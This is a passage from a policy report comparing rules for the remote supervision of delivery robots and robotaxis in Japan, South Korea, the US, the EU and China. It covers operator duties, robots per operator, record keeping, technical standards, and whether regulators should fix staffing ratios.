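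Like a car driver, the operator has a legal duty to handle the controls reliably and not endanger anyone. According to the Shimane circular, an officer can order a drunk operator to hand over to a colleague. Officers can also order operators to put down a phone, take out earphones that keep them from hearing the street, or get a robot off a road it has failed to finish crossing. They can also order operators to stop a robot from using sound or light to make pedestrians give way, which probably rules out the polite requests that indoor robots make when someone is in their path.

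Officers can give these orders by telephone or through the robot's own audio link, and can stop or move the robot themselves. If a company breaks the rules, the commission can suspend its operation until the company fixes the problem.

Police can also demand specifications, records of remote operation and communication, past locations and staff rosters. The rosters matter when several people can control one robot, because the company must be able to establish afterwards who was in charge. The circular sets no period for keeping any of this, so a company that deletes its logs after a week may have none to hand over.

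### Four robots per operator

Japanese police ask each company how many robots one person will operate at most and how it trains that person. The Shimane circular sets no limit on that number, but it instructs officers to check that operators can fulfil their duty at all times, which discourages companies from assigning many robots to one person.

METI's *第１１回 自動走行ロボットを活用した配送の実現に向けた官民協議会 議事要旨* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 meeting at which the Robot Delivery Association, which has certified robots from nine companies, said that one operator watches at most four robots under the notification system. When the operator intervenes with one, the others stop. The association wants to raise the number, keep the other robots moving during an intervention, and reconsider how much constant watching is necessary.

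Stopping the others becomes expensive as the fleet grows. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help for every hour it drives by itself. With n robots, each hour of driving then comes with 2n minutes of standstill for most of the fleet:

share of time driving = 60 ÷ (60 + 2n)

The share is 88% with four robots and 60% with 20. The rule protects pedestrians from a robot that nobody is watching, but 20 stationary robots take up a lot of pavement. A company would do better to let robots with a clear path continue and stop only those that are about to cross a road.

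Exceeding 6 km/h can make a delivery robot an ordinary car under Japanese traffic law, as it did when the online retailer Rakuten tested one at 8 km/h in Tokyo in March 2026. The robot did not fit on a normal brake tester, so Rakuten had to prove its stopping distance in other ways. Rakuten also put reflective tape on the back of the robot, ran it only in daylight and posted safety staff. When Panasonic tested its robot at up to 9 km/h, staff could no longer follow behind it, so the company stationed them along the route with wireless stop buttons, which nobody had to press.

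The association also plans to have members report accidents within 24 hours and to collect reports of near misses, so that it can revise its safety standards. Until then, other companies may not learn from one company's accident.

### South Korea's certificates

In South Korea, robots with a safety certificate can use the pavement with the status of pedestrians, under a law that took effect in November 2023, according to Daum's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*. Smart City Korea's *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robots* (2023) gives the limits as 500 kg and 15 km/h, with a lower top speed for robots over 100 kg.

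Physics supports such a threshold because the energy of a collision rises in proportion to mass but with the square of speed. A robot at South Korea's 15 km/h has just over six times the energy of the same robot at Japan's 6 km/h. Reducing speed is therefore the most effective way to offset extra weight.

South Korea's safety certificate for outdoor mobile robots is based on Article 40-2 of the Intelligent Robots Act and a 2025 ministry notice, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Notification of "Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification"*. Operators also need insurance, as Evans (2023) reports in *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea*. Hyundai's MobED Pro obtained a certificate in June 2026, but Shin (2026) reports in *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets* that it was still not allowed on pedestrian crossings.

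Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations* reports that in July 2022 the government stopped requiring staff to accompany robots in outdoor trials. This change, which came before certification, was the most important one for supervision. If every robot needs its own escort, fan-out cannot exceed one, so Baemin could not have reached more than 20 robots per operator without this change.

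### American pavements and Californian streets

State and city rules in the United States can differ widely. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows delivery robots weighing up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 25 mph on roads. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance allowed only testing, with at most three robots per company and nine citywide. It limited them to 3 mph and required a person within 30 feet (nine metres). An attendant that close can free a stuck robot in seconds, but a delivery company that staffs its robots this way saves no labour.

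California's robotaxi rules focus more on emergencies. Since 2018, the state has required driverless test cars to have a communication link with remote staff and companies to monitor each car's status continuously. From July 2026, a law known as AB 1777 also requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The law also lets officials send an electronic message marking an area, after which the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

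Both deadlines cover only the start of a response. A company could answer a call within 30 seconds and still take an hour to move the car. It could also send its instruction within two minutes while the cars were stuck behind one another, as some were in the San Francisco blackout. A full test would measure how long it takes to clear the street.

AB 1777 also lets police issue the company a notice of noncompliance when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law, because they could not write an ordinary ticket for such a car. The notice goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A series of notices for the same manoeuvre could reveal a software fault across the fleet.

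California has required a crash recorder since its first law on self-driving cars, in 2012. The car must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. That minimum doesn't cover the time after impact, which is when the car in the Cruise accident dragged the pedestrian. A better rule would also cover the time until emergency crews release the vehicle.

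### Voluntary standards

Standards can fill in details that laws leave open, although companies can usually choose whether to follow them. In the EU, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one the Commission has formally referenced), its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

ISO 13482 covers the robot itself and gives little guidance on how a company should staff a control room. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards, build in protective stops and tell users about the remaining risks. The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people, and ISO has since drafted a successor for service robots in general.

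ISO 31101, published in 2023, addresses that gap. It applies to the organisation that provides a service with robots, such as a delivery company or a shopping mall. That organisation must assess the risks at its own site, make sure its staff are competent, investigate incidents and correct their causes. Of these standards, ISO 31101 comes closest to covering the arrangements a stranded robot needs, but the provider chooses its own staffing levels and response times.

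IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines scales from zero to five for how transparent an autonomous system is to users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. Each group has its own scale, so a robot that keeps a detailed log could score well for investigators but badly for the public if bystanders can't tell what it is doing. A buyer or regulator has to decide which level to demand.

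### The rules side by side

The Machinery Regulation, Japan's traffic rules and California's robotaxi rules say the most about supervision and records.

| | EU machinery, from January 2027 | Japan, small delivery robots | California, robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must watch | A remote supervisor, not continuously | An operator able to drive the robot remotely | Remote staff; continuous status monitoring in driverless tests |
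| How fast help must come | No fixed time | No fixed time; police check emergency staffing | Hotline answered in 30 seconds; order to clear an area sent in two minutes |
| What the company must record | Software changes for five years; safety decisions of self-evolving systems for one year | No fixed period; police can demand operation, communication and location records | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, for three years |
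| Who may see it | National authorities, to check compliance | Police and public safety commissions | State regulators; San Francisco still lacks the details of each stoppage |

None of the three limits how many robots one person may supervise or sets a deadline for companies to collect a robot that blocks a pavement. They also don't require companies to publish how often their remote staff help. California came closest, with yearly public counts of how often test cars left autonomous mode, but these excluded the questions that driverless cars send to remote staff.

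### Whether to fix a ratio by law

Regulators can set a minimum ratio of remote supervisors to vehicles, as China's transport ministry did in December 2023 with guidelines requiring at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis.

Such a rule is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to count the people on shift and the vehicles on the road. It also protects operators from employers who keep assigning them more robots, and it provides spare staff for the worst day. In the blackout example, the Chinese ratio would have supplied 276 agents, more than twice the number needed to avoid a lasting queue.

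Requiring a fixed staffing ratio would be expensive. At one agent for every three cars, Waymo would have needed 1,000 agents on duty for its February 2026 fleet instead of about 70, and most would have been idle on a normal day. At four robots per operator, the customary ratio in Japan, Serve would need 500 operators on duty with 2,000 robots out. Companies might meet the ratio by hiring cheaper, less experienced staff, who would respond badly to requests for help.

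No single ratio of robots to human agents suits every robot, because one agent can supervise far fewer robots when each needs help more often. A ratio based on ordinary days would leave too few agents during a blackout. A fixed ratio also gives a company no reward for building robots that need less help.

The case against a fixed ratio is stronger, at least for slow delivery robots, but it does not justify leaving staffing entirely to companies. A regulator could instead limit the wait for an operator and for a field crew, and require companies to withdraw robots when waits exceed those limits. Japan's notification system is a starting point because companies there already declare a maximum number of robots per operator. The regulator could also require them to show, in a drill with many simultaneous requests, that their staff can cope with that number.

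Enforcing a maximum wait would require companies to disclose how often their robots ask for help and how long the robots wait for it. Companies object that these figures are trade secrets, and rivals could learn from them how good the software is. A more serious objection is that publishing the figures could make robots less safe, because a company can quickly lower its request rate by programming its robots to guess instead of asking.

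Regulators could reduce that incentive by collecting request rates confidentially, together with data on collisions and waiting times, so that a fall in requests would not count as progress if collisions rose. The case for publishing the time, place and length of each blockage is much stronger than the case for publishing request rates. These details describe what happened on a public street and reveal little about the software, and a city can use them to decide which ramps and junctions to keep clear.
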